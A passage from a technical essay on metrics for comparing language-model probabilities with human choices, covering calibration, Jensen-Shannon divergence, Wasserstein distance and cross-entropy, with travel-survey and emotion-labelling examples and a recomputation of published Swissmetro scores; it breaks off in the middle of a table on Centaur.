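ECE is 0 for both the correct and the even predictor and 0.8 for the swapped one, so it cannot show that the correct predictor is more useful than the even one. Individual cross-entropy is the average of minus the log of the probability given to each person's choice, and lower is better. It is 0.33 for the correct predictor and 0.69 for the even one.

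Medical statisticians face the same limits with models that predict a patient's risk of disease. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* describes four levels of calibration: strong, moderate, weak and "in the large". Each implies the next. Strong calibration corresponds to exact case probabilities, moderate calibration to full calibration with two outcomes, and calibration in the large to matching overall shares. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) say in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models* that strong calibration "occurs only in utopia".

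Researchers can check a model's probabilities against exact values when the prompt determines those values. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) described a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and asked for the colour of one drawn at random. GPT-4o correctly ranked red first but gave it a probability of 99.7%, when the correct value is just over 50%. Researchers can't make the same check with travel surveys, because the true probabilities are unknown.

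### What the travel studies call calibration

Alsaleh and Farooq say their fine-tuned model, LiTransMC, has "near-perfect distributional calibration", which refers only to overall shares. Liu and colleagues also compare overall shares but do not call the result calibration. In *CALM*, a simulation of travel in New York City, Cheng (2026) uses "calibration" to mean adjusting a constant for each mode so that the simulated shares match survey data.

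The swapped predictor would score perfectly on any of these comparisons. Both Swissmetro studies also score individual predictions, which would reveal its errors. But neither study recorded the probabilities needed to test confidence calibration or full calibration. Counting the recorded answers separately for men and women, or for car users and train users, could test subgroup shares.

### Correct answers and human disagreement

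Much research on calibration in language models uses questions with one correct answer. A calibrated model is then right on 80% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 0.8, regardless of how many people would give the same answer.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early study of this kind. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. It got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Models further trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated at first, but a single temperature adjustment corrected most of the error on several tests.

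Later results are mixed. Lovering and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found GPT models well calibrated in this sense and a 2025 study that found the opposite. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held trivia contests between 17 human teams and three models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each question was a series of increasingly easy clues, and a team could interrupt to answer at any point. Sung and colleagues concluded that people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated. However, the question writers had tried to provoke confident wrong answers from an older model, so the contests may exaggerate how overconfident models are on ordinary questions.

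When people choose between a train and a car, no answer is correct for everyone. A model that gives town residents a 90% chance of taking the train is predicting that about 90% of them will take it and the rest will drive. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual calibration measures fail in such cases because researchers often treat the majority's answer as correct.

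In the travel example, if the majority choice counts as correct, the answer is "train" for every town resident and "car" for every villager. The correct predictor's top-1 pick is always right, but its confidence is 0.9, so its ECE is 0.1. The even predictor has a confidence of 0.5 and agrees with the majority half the time, so its ECE is 0. To reach an ECE of 0, the correct predictor would have to give every town resident a 100% probability of taking the train.

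Baan and colleagues demonstrated this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of several thousand pairs of texts in which 100 people judged how the texts in each pair were related in meaning. A hypothetical predictor that gave the exact vote shares for every pair had an ECE of 0.25 on one part of the data. RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for the task, had a better ECE of 0.14 despite predicting the votes much less accurately.

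One proposal is to test whether the probabilities are right for each item by comparing the predicted and human distributions, using measures such as total variation distance. Adjusting the temperature reduced RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced its average distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. It also left fewer items with almost perfect predictions.

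Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, found a similar conflict when they compared models with people who had guessed the next word of a text. The average total variation distance between two separate sets of human guesses was 0.42, partly because each set was small. The distance from human guesses was 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.76 for ChatGPT. Yet when the word in the original text counted as correct, GPT-2 had an ECE of 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the human guesses.

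Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept much of this criticism but keep ECE. They score each prediction against an answer drawn at random from the human responses instead of the majority answer. In a simulated example where people split 70/30 on some items, adjusting a model's temperature to fit the majority answers lowered ECE against those answers from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE against randomly drawn answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

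Travel surveys provide data of this kind, because each record is one person's choice rather than a majority vote. When scored against individual choices, the correct predictor in the travel example has an ECE of 0, as it should. But the even predictor also has an ECE of 0, because ECE still tests only confidence. Tao and colleagues therefore also use scores that assess the whole distribution. The measure that Baan and colleagues prefer, total variation distance, is 0 for the correct predictor and 0.4 for the even one.

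That measure needs many responses per item, however. Baan and colleagues call it a *proper scoring rule*, a score that is best on average when the forecast equals the true probabilities, but it doesn't have this property if each item has only one response. Suppose 90% of a town's residents take the train and 10% drive. The forecast (0.9, 0.1) has a distance of 0.1 from the outcome for a resident who takes the train and 0.9 for one who drives, an average of 0.18. The forecast (1, 0) has an average distance of 0.10, so a model would score better by giving driving a probability of zero.

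The two kinds of calibration can coincide when a question has a correct answer and people's votes are a reliable guide to it. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the example of questions whose votes split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% among four options. The votes are calibrated if the most popular option is correct on 60% of those questions, and the others on 20%, 10% and 10%. A model that reproduced the vote shares would then also be calibrated to the correct answers. If the most popular option were correct on 90% of the questions, the same model would still predict the vote shares perfectly but would be underconfident about the correct answers.

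## Jensen-Shannon divergence

Both Swissmetro studies use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to compare predicted shares with observed shares. JSD is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and increases as they become more different. It is an average of two Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Suppose the true shares are p and a forecaster uses q instead. Whenever someone chooses an option, the forecaster's log loss is minus the log of the probability that q gave to that option. KL divergence is the average extra log loss from using q rather than p:

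KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. An option with a true share of zero adds nothing to the sum.

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and it can be infinite just because a model never predicts a rare option. In the test set of Liu and colleagues, 6.0% of the choices were for the train, 53.3% for the Swissmetro and 40.7% for the car. Suppose a model predicts 0%, 60% and 40%. If p is the observed distribution and q is the predicted one, the train term of KL(p‖q) is 0.06 × ln(0.06 / 0), which makes the whole divergence infinite however good the other two predictions are. In KL(q‖p), the train term is zero and the total is only 0.064. Replacing the zero prediction with a tiny positive number makes KL(p‖q) finite, but the result then depends on the number chosen.

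### The midpoint distribution

JSD, which Lin introduced in a 1991 paper, solves both problems by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them:

m = ½ (p + q)

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

JSD is symmetric because swapping p and q changes neither the midpoint nor the sum. It is also always finite, because each option's share in the midpoint is at least half its share in either distribution, so the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2. In the example, the train's midpoint share is 3%, and the train term of KL(p‖m) is 0.06 × ln 2, or 0.042. The JSD of the whole forecast is 0.022.

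The same limit on the ratio also sets an upper bound on JSD. Neither KL divergence can exceed ln 2, about 0.693, and both reach that value only when the distributions have no option in common. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1. Dividing a value in natural logs by 0.693 converts it to base 2, so the forecast with no train passengers has a JSD of 0.022 in natural logs and 0.031 in base 2.

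JSD can also be written in terms of entropy:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws one traveller from the observed distribution if it lands heads and from the predicted distribution if it lands tails, and reveals only the traveller's mode. In base 2, JSD is the average information, in bits, that the mode gives about the coin toss. If JSD is 1, the mode is always enough to identify which distribution the traveller came from, while at 0.031 one traveller's mode gives almost no information about this.

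JSD is not a distance in the mathematical sense because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two points never exceed the sum of their distances to a third. For example, a choice between two options could have the forecasts (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). In base 2, the JSD between the first and the last is 1, but the JSD from each of them to the middle one is 0.311, for a sum of 0.622. The square root of JSD satisfies the inequality. In this example, it is 1 between the first and the last, and the sum through the middle one is 0.558 + 0.558 = 1.116.

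"Jensen-Shannon distance" usually means the square root of the divergence. The `jensenshannon` function in the Python library SciPy returns this root, which makes small values look much larger. For example, a divergence of 0.0021 becomes 0.046. Two reported JSD values are therefore comparable only if they use the same logarithm base and are either both divergences or both square roots.

### Small gaps and rare options

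When the predicted shares are close to the observed ones, a simple formula gives nearly the same result as the exact definition in natural logs:

JSD(p, q) ≈ ⅛ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / mᵢ

Because the formula squares the gaps, halving every error cuts the JSD to a quarter. Ratios between two JSDs therefore exaggerate differences in accuracy. If one model's JSD is 100 times lower than another's, its errors are typically about 10 times smaller.

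The formula also divides each squared gap by the option's share, so an error of a given size counts for more when the option is rare. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute gaps, treats all options alike. Compare two forecasts for the Swissmetro test set, where the observed shares are 6.0%, 53.3% and 40.7%:

| Predicted train / Swissmetro / car | Total variation | JSD (natural logs) |
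|---|---|---|
| 4.0% / 55.3% / 40.7% | 0.020 | 0.0011 |
| 6.0% / 55.3% / 38.7% | 0.020 | 0.0002 |

Both forecasts overstate the Swissmetro's share of travellers by two percentage points. The first understates the train's share by the same amount and the second understates the car's, and the first has a JSD five times as high as the second.

The better treatment depends on the purpose. A two-point error in the train share equals a third of train passengers, which matters a great deal to the train operator. For someone estimating total road traffic, it matters no more than a two-point error in any other mode's share. Total variation is also easier to explain, since a value of 0.020 means that changing the predicted mode of 2% of travellers would make the shares correct.

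Alsaleh and Farooq observed that rare options affected JSD in the Brightwater survey, where several modes have small shares. They note that a shift from 1% to 3% is small in absolute terms but large in relative terms. Across their runs on this survey, JSD varied widely, while the mean absolute error of the shares stayed between about 0.02 and 0.12.

That range is narrow partly because mean absolute error divides the sum of the gaps by the number of options. With three options, a mean absolute error of 0.12 corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.18. With the nine options that Alsaleh and Farooq count in this comparison, it corresponds to 0.54, so the predicted modes of more than half the travellers would have to change. Mean absolute errors are therefore hard to compare between choice sets of different sizes.

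### Recomputing the Swissmetro scores

The best method of Liu and colleagues, which draws a persona for each traveller using a fitted function, predicted shares of 4.0% for the train, 51.7% for the Swissmetro and 44.3% for the car. The midpoints between these and the observed shares are 5.0%, 52.5% and 42.5%. In natural logs, the three options contribute:

- train: ½ [0.060 ln(0.060 / 0.050) + 0.040 ln(0.040 / 0.050)] = 0.00101
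- Swissmetro: ½ [0.533 ln(0.533 / 0.525) + 0.517 ln(0.517 / 0.525)] = 0.00006
- car: ½ [0.407 ln(0.407 / 0.425) + 0.443 ln(0.443 / 0.425)] = 0.00038

The total is 0.00145, or 0.0021 in base 2. The approximation gives 0.00144. The train accounts for more than two thirds of the total, although the error for the car is nearly twice as large in percentage points.

The preprint by Liu and colleagues gives this method a JSD of 0.021, ten times the base-2 value. The other four methods in their results have the same discrepancy:

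| Method | Predicted train / Swissmetro / car | Total variation | JSD, natural logs | JSD, base 2 | JSD in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 2.0% / 77.5% / 20.5% | 0.242 | 0.0335 | 0.0483 | 0.483 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 3.3% / 70.0% / 26.7% | 0.167 | 0.0150 | 0.0216 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 3.5% / 65.0% / 31.5% | 0.117 | 0.0075 | 0.0108 | 0.108 |
| Persona from same group | 3.5% / 49.7% / 46.8% | 0.061 | 0.0030 | 0.0044 | 0.044 |
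| Persona from fitted function | 4.0% / 51.7% / 44.3% | 0.036 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 | 0.021 |

A constant factor of ten in every row suggests a scaling or decimal error rather than a different measure. The formula in the preprint does not explain it either. Although the preprint labels the formula as JSD, it has no midpoint:

½ [Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) + Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)]

This formula is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions, or half the symmetrised KL divergence. Unlike JSD, it has no upper limit and becomes infinite if a model never predicts an option that people chose. When the two distributions are close, it is about four times the JSD. For the best persona method it gives 0.0058 in natural logs and 0.0084 in base 2, neither of which matches 0.021. The study has since appeared in a journal as *Aligning LLM with Humans for Travel Choices*, but these scores and this formula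 come from the preprint.

The error does not affect the order of the five methods or the ratios between their scores. The best persona method's JSD is still 95.7% lower than the multinomial logit model's, as Liu and colleagues report. Its total variation distance is 85% lower, a smaller reduction because total variation does not square the gaps.

Liu and colleagues also report in the preprint that the persona method reduced JSD by 90.3% compared with GPT-4o with worked examples, from 0.216 to 0.021. This is an error, because 0.216 is the JSD for GPT-4o without examples. With examples, GPT-4o's JSD is 0.108, so the reduction is 81%.

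### The claimed 86-fold improvement

The factor of ten matters because another study uses the numbers. Alsaleh and Farooq compare a JSD of 0.000245 for LiTransMC, their fine-tuned model, with the preprint's 0.021, and conclude that LiTransMC reduced the divergence "by roughly eighty-six times".

The paper's formula does use the midpoint, but it doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If the logs are natural, the correct figure for the persona method is 0.00145 and the improvement is about 6-fold. If they are base 2, the figure is 0.0021 and the improvement about 8.5-fold. Because JSD grows with the square of the errors in the shares, either ratio means those errors are typically two to three times smaller.

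The same correction applies to the untuned models. The best of them, a version of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion parameters, had a JSD of 0.000986, which looks 21 times better than the persona method's 0.021. On a common scale, it is only 1.5 or 2.1 times better, depending on the base of the logarithm. LiTransMC's four-fold reduction in JSD relative to this untuned model is unaffected because both scores come from the same study.

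Even the corrected ratios compare results on different travellers. The LiTransMC score comes from 200 choices and the persona method's from 400 others. Random samples from the Swissmetro data can have quite different mode shares. According to *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance* (2026), a comparison of statistical and machine-learning models, the dataset contains 8.7% train, 58.5% Swissmetro and 32.8% car choices. The JSD between those shares and the shares in Liu and colleagues' test set is 0.0040 in natural logs, nearly three times the persona method's score. Some of that difference may arise because Liu and colleagues kept only situations with all three modes available.

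LiTransMC's score also reflects a difference of very few answers. Starting from the shares in the whole dataset, moving 4 of 200 answers from the car to the Swissmetro would produce a JSD of about 0.00024 in natural logs. The persona method's predictions were off by about 14 answers in 400. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance in samples of a few hundred, so the two scores are weak evidence that one method predicts shares better than the other.

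### Pooled shares and individual items

In all of these comparisons, the researchers pooled the travellers' choices into one set of shares and calculated a single JSD. When several people have responded to the same item, such as a survey question or a text, researchers can instead calculate a JSD for each item and average the results.

The average over items is never lower than the JSD of the pooled shares, provided that both use the same weights. Errors in opposite directions cancel when the items are pooled, but JSD cannot be negative, so nothing cancels when it is calculated for each item separately. In the earlier example, where 90% of town residents take the train and 90% of villagers drive, the even and swapped predictors match the pooled shares but not those of either place:

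| Predictor | JSD of pooled shares | Average JSD of the two places (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Even | 0 | 0.147 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0.531 |

Cheng used the pooled version to evaluate the New York City simulation. Adjusting the constant for each mode reduced the average natural-log JSD over ten runs from 0.156 to 0.0039, measured against survey respondents whom Cheng had not used for the adjustment. But the constants change each mode's overall share, and pooled JSD compares only those shares, so the reduction is little evidence that the simulation now assigns the right travellers to each mode.

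Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, averaged the Jensen-Shannon divergence over 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled the emotion in each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers then had four language models label each comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. Each label's share of the 40 answers gave the model's distribution for that comment.

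They also tested RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, in a version that other developers had fine-tuned on labelled comments from the same collection. The table shows the average JSD per comment in base 2:

| Model | Average JSD per comment |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 |

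These values are hundreds of times higher than the Swissmetro scores, but the two are not directly comparable. In the Swissmetro scores, errors about different travellers can cancel, and there are only three travel modes. With 28 labels and a few people per comment, even a perfect model would have a JSD well above zero. For example, if people were evenly split between two emotions, three randomly chosen people would all pick the same one a quarter of the time. A model that predicted the even split exactly would have an average JSD of 0.09 from such groups of three.

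However, that cannot explain most of the error. All the models were closest to people on comments where everyone had chosen the same emotion, but even there the average JSD was between 0.31 and 0.56 for the four general-purpose models, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. A model that gave the unanimous emotion a probability of one half would have a JSD of 0.31, and one that gave it a quarter would have 0.55. The general-purpose models therefore often chose emotions that none of the people had.

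Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes answers more varied, slightly improved the average JSD, from 0.547 to 0.454 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini. The averages also depend on the mix of comments. Comments on which no two people agreed make up only 6.3% of the full collection, but Inoshita and colleagues deliberately made them a quarter of their sample. The models did worst on these comments, so a random sample would probably have given a lower average JSD.

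One of the study's experiments shows that little of the error per item comes from errors in the pooled shares. Three of the four models chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points too often and "neutral" too rarely. Inoshita and colleagues estimated the average error for each emotion on part of the data, subtracted it from the predictions for the remaining comments and rescaled the results. This reduced the average JSD from 0.558 to 0.505 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.584 to 0.518 for Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it from 0.453 to 0.487 for Qwen3-8B. The best of the three corrections they tried, which adjusted each emotion's probabilities more flexibly, reduced the JSD by at most 14%. None of the three brought a general-purpose model close to RoBERTa.

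Averaging JSD over items doesn't work for the Swissmetro data, because each choice situation has only one recorded response. If the model's probabilities for each traveller were compared with a distribution that gives 100% to the chosen mode, the average JSD would be lower for overconfident forecasts, as with total variation distance. For example, if a town resident has a 90% chance of taking the train, the forecast with the lowest expected JSD gives the train 99.8%. Researchers can avoid this by grouping similar travellers and comparing the predicted and observed shares in each group, provided the groups are large enough for the shares to be meaningful.

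### Ordered answers

JSD and total variation distance ignore any order among the options. That suits travel modes such as the train, the car and the Swissmetro, which have no natural order. But many survey questions have answers on a scale, such as from "very important" to "not at all important". Predicting "somewhat important" for someone who answered "very important" is a smaller error than predicting "not at all important".

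The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. If each distribution is a set of piles of sand along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, with work equal to the amount of sand multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For N answers spaced one step apart, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares:

W(p, q) = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, for k = 1 to N − 1

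Here Pₖ is the share of people who gave one of the first k answers, and Qₖ is the predicted share. Suppose 40% of people give the first of four answers and 20% give each of the others. Two forecasts both put the first answer at only 20%. One moves the missing 20% to the second answer and the other moves it to the fourth:

| Forecast | Total variation | JSD (natural logs) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
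| 20% / 40% / 20% / 20% | 0.20 | 0.034 | 0.20 |
| 20% / 20% / 20% / 40% | 0.20 | 0.034 | 0.60 |

Only the Wasserstein distance separates the two. It requires all steps between adjacent answers to be equally large, which may be wrong for answers such as "often", "sometimes" and "never".

The choice between these measures can change a study's conclusion. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared models' token probabilities with the answers to Pew Research Center surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories. They averaged the JSD over the questions, and also calculated a score based on the Wasserstein distance:

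score = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

A score of 1 means the model matched people's answers exactly. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 on questions that did not mention religion and about 0.902 on those that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.946 to about 0.899. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the models represent views on religion less accurately. Yet GPT-4o-mini's average JSD was almost the same on both sets of questions, and Gemini's was 0.018 lower on the religious ones, which means a slightly better match.

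The answer formats could explain the disagreement, because dividing by N − 1 makes the score depend on the number of answers. If a model misplaces 20% of people by one step, its score falls by 0.20 on a yes-or-no question but by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. A set with more yes-or-no questions would therefore tend to score lower, even if the models were no worse at predicting it. The models may also have misplaced people by more steps on religious questions, which JSD would not detect. Comparing the two sets separately for each answer format would help distinguish these explanations.

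The study's other JSD results are harder to interpret because Shankar and colleagues define the score as a divergence but describe some results as Jensen-Shannon distances, which are the square roots of divergences. When they asked the open model Gemma 3 about religion in Sri Lanka, the reported value fell from 0.47 with English prompts to 0.32 with Sinhala ones. For a single question, a distance of 0.47 would correspond to a divergence of only 0.22. Either measure would show a decrease, but the values cannot be compared with those of another study until it is clear which measure was reported.

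## Cross-entropy

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions, but a travel survey records only one choice per person in each situation. *Individual cross-entropy* scores a model's probabilities directly against such single choices. For each of N recorded choices, one takes the probability qₙ(yₙ) that the model gave to the option yₙ the person chose, then averages minus the logs:

individual cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σₙ ln qₙ(yₙ)

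The 45-year-old traveller has probabilities of 0.10 for the train, 0.55 for the Swissmetro and 0.35 for the car. Using natural logs, the loss is 2.30 nats if the traveller takes the train, 0.60 if they take the Swissmetro and 1.05 if they take the car. This score is also called log loss, logarithmic score or average negative log-likelihood.

### The lowest possible score

If a traveller's true choice probabilities are p and the model predicts q, the expected loss splits into two parts:

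−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution, which no forecast can change. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero only when q equals p, so only the true probabilities minimize the expected loss.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution the outcome is drawn from, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Individual cross-entropy is strictly proper, but total variation distance and JSD are not proper when each case has only one recorded choice.

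Even an exact forecast has a positive cross-entropy unless people's choices are certain. If 90% of a group take the train and 10% drive, the lowest expected score is 0.325. If they split evenly, it is 0.693. A score of 0.50 would therefore be poor for the first group, and for the second it could only come from luck in a small sample.

The relevant quantity is the excess of cross-entropy over the entropy, but the entropy is unknown in most surveys. It cancels when we subtract two models' scores on the same choices, because it is the same for both. It doesn't cancel in a percentage reduction. A fall in cross-entropy from 0.70 to 0.65 is a 7% reduction, but if the entropy is 0.60, it halves the excess.

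Cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, with two outcomes, if two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount, the one closer to 50% gets the better expected score. If 90% of people take the train, a forecast of 98% raises cross-entropy 0.084 nats above its minimum, while a forecast of 82% raises it only 0.025 nats.

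The penalty can become very large for instruction-tuned models. Jang and colleagues observed a gap of 14 between the log-probabilities of two answers in GPT-4o. If a model favored the first answer by that much and 30% of people chose the second, the average penalty would be 4.2 nats, about six times the score for giving both answers a probability of one half.

### Three predictors with the same shares

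The correct, even and swapped predictors for the town and the villages all have a pooled JSD of zero, but their individual cross-entropies are 0.325, 0.693 and 2.083. The even predictor has a higher cross-entropy than the correct one although both are fully calibrated, so a higher cross-entropy does not always mean worse calibration.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives a way to separate the two reasons for a high score. The score equals the entropy of the overall shares, minus resolution, plus a penalty for miscalibration. The entropy is the score from forecasting the overall shares for everyone. Resolution measures how much choices differ between groups of people who receive different forecasts. For cross-entropy, resolution and the penalty are both average KL divergences. Resolution compares each group's observed shares with the overall shares,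 and the penalty compares the group's observed shares with its forecast.

| Predictor | Entropy of overall shares | Resolution (subtracted) | Miscalibration (added) | Individual cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Even | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Swapped | 0.693 | 0.368 | 1.758 | 2.083 |

The swapped predictor separates the two places as well as the correct one does, and exchanging its two probabilities would fix it completely. Adjusting the even predictor's output could not fix it, because it gives everyone the same forecast. In real data, estimating the two terms is as hard as checking full calibration, but the total score can be computed without grouping similar forecasts.

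### The likelihood of a choice model

Transport researchers have long used individual cross-entropy under another name. They usually fit a multinomial logit model by maximizing its log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the recorded choices. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, write it as:

LL(β) = Σₘ Σₛ Σⱼ yₘₛⱼ ln pₘₛⱼ

Here β contains the weights on the options' attributes, and pₘₛⱼ is the probability that respondent m picks option j in situation s. The indicator yₘₛⱼ is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so only the chosen option's probability contributes to LL. Dividing LL by the number of choices and reversing the sign gives individual cross-entropy. For instance, a log-likelihood of −320 on 400 choices gives a cross-entropy of 0.80.

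Mao and Zhao fitted this model separately to people's choices between pairs of hypothetical immigrants and to 10,000 such choices by each of two GPT models. The comparison showed which attributes mattered to people and to the GPT models. They did not score the GPT models' probabilities against people's choices, which would require the probability each GPT model assigned to the immigrant a person picked.

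Researchers can compare a language model with a logit model by computing each one's cross-entropy on the same new choices. The language model may give some probability to tokens that name no option, so researchers must decide whether to rescale the option probabilities to sum to 1. If these tokens receive 10%, leaving the probabilities as they are adds −ln 0.90, or 0.105 nats, to every loss. Rescaling removes this penalty and measures only how the model divides probability among the options. This makes the comparison fairer, because a logit model gives probability only to the options.

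### Share cross-entropy

Alsaleh and Farooq report a score called cross-entropy for every model they tested, but it is a different quantity. They calculate it once per run, from the observed shares p and the predicted shares p̂ of the whole sample:

share cross-entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln p̂ᵢ

This *share cross-entropy* is the entropy of the observed shares plus the KL divergence of the predicted shares from the observed shares. Like pooled JSD, it does not depend on which person received which prediction. In the town and villages example, it is 0.693 for all three predictors with averaged probabilities.

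The two scores also have different minimums. Share cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the observed shares, which is 0.693 in the example, while the correct predictor has an individual cross-entropy of 0.325 because it uses information about where people live. A model's individual cross-entropy can therefore be lower than its share cross-entropy, so one study's individual score should not be compared with another's share score.

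In the Swissmetro results of Liu and colleagues, comparing raw cross-entropies understates the difference between two methods, because neither score can fall below the entropy of the observed shares. That entropy is 0.870 in their test set. The share cross-entropy, calculated from the published shares, is 0.876 for their best persona method and 1.016 for the multinomial logit model. The persona method's score is only 14% lower, but its excess over the entropy is 96% lower, at 0.006 rather than 0.146.

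Alsaleh and Farooq trained LiTransMC by minimizing the individual kind of cross-entropy, computed over the tokens of the correct answer, and evaluated it with the share kind. The share kind is calculated only from counts of recorded answers, so a model that was 51% sure of every answer would get the same score as one that was 99% sure if they gave the same answers. Alsaleh and Farooq nevertheless describe it as sensitive to overconfidence or underconfidence.

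Individual cross-entropy isn't a useful substitute when a study has recorded only one answer from the model per traveller. Giving that answer a probability of 1 makes the loss infinite for every error. If the other options are each given a probability of one billionth, each error has a loss of 20.7 nats and each correct answer has a loss of almost zero. The score is then the error rate multiplied by 20.7, which contains no information about the model's probabilities.

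### Options that a model never predicts

Like KL divergence, share cross-entropy becomes infinite if a model never predicts an option that someone chose. To avoid this, Alsaleh and Farooq add a constant ε of one billionth to every share before rescaling:

p̂ᵢ(smoothed) = (p̂ᵢ + ε) / (1 + 3ε)

Adding a small amount in this way is called smoothing. An option that appears in no answer gets a predicted share of about 10⁻⁹, and −ln 10⁻⁹ is 20.7. If 5% of people chose that option, it adds 0.05 × 20.7, or about 1.04 nats, to the score. The same omission adds only 0.017 to JSD, which is bounded and needs no smoothing.

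A single answer can account for most of that difference. If a model named the option once in a run of 200 test cases, the option's predicted share would be 0.5% and its contribution would fall from 1.04 to 0.26 nats. At a temperature of 0.5 or 1.0, chance may determine whether a model names a rare option once or never.

This explains the spikes on the Brightwater survey, where share cross-entropy ranged from about 1.6 to 11. With 200 answers, a model that names every chosen option at least once cannot score above −ln 0.005, or 5.3, so any higher score must come from options it never named. A score of 11 requires those options to make up roughly half of people's choices. This is consistent with the highest mean absolute error on the survey, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.54.

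Alsaleh and Farooq correctly attribute the spikes to options that received no predictions. They also found spikes on Swissmetro, especially for Mistral 7B and Stealth 1.3 7B without examples in the prompt. For Brightwater, they add that confident mistakes on rare, atypical cases raised cross-entropy. This cannot be a separate cause, because the formula does not include individual cases or confidence, so a mistake about one traveller affects the score only by changing the totals.

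The smoothing constant can also decide which of two models ranks higher. The observed shares in the Swissmetro test set are 6.0%, 53.3% and 40.7%. Forecast A is the earlier one without train passengers (0%, 60% and 40%). Forecast B is 1%, 80% and 19%, which is far off for both larger modes. Total variation distance is 0.067 for A and 0.267 for B, and JSD is 0.022 for A and 0.044 for B, so both measures favour A.

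| Smoothing of the predicted shares | Share cross-entropy, A | Share cross-entropy, B |
|---|---|---|
| ε = one billionth | 1.889 | 1.071 |
| ε = one millionth | 1.474 | 1.071 |
| ε = one thousandth | 1.061 | 1.066 |
| one extra answer per option, with 400 cases | 1.007 | 1.058 |

B appears much better than A with the smallest constant, but A is better with the largest adjustment, even though the forecasts are the same. The last row has a clearer justification than the others because its adjustment depends on the number of answers. If the model never chooses the train in 400 answers, its probability of choosing the train is probably low, but 400 answers are too few to establish that it is as low as one in a billion.

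Individual cross-entropy has the same problem if a model's probabilities contain zeros. Token probabilities are never exactly zero, though a service that reports only the most likely tokens may omit some options. Verbalized distributions can contain 0%, and counts of repeated answers are often zero for some options. A study should therefore report its smoothing rule and how many zeros it replaced. If another reasonable rule changes the ranking, the data don't support a firm conclusion about which model is better.

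### Centaur

The best-known use of individual cross-entropy to compare language models with people comes from psychology. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) brought together the results of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10.7 million choices. They named this dataset Psych-101 and trained Llama 3.1 70B further on it to produce Centaur. Each text in the dataset contained one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what they saw, their choices and any feedback. The training loss was computed only on the choices.

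The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. For every test choice, the model received the session up to that point, including the person's earlier choices. Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without this training and 0.56 for 14 older statistical and cognitive models, each designed for particular kinds of experiment. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's choices, exp(−loss), was 0.64 for Centaur, 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the older models. Centaur beat the older models in all but one of the experiments those models covered.

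It also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
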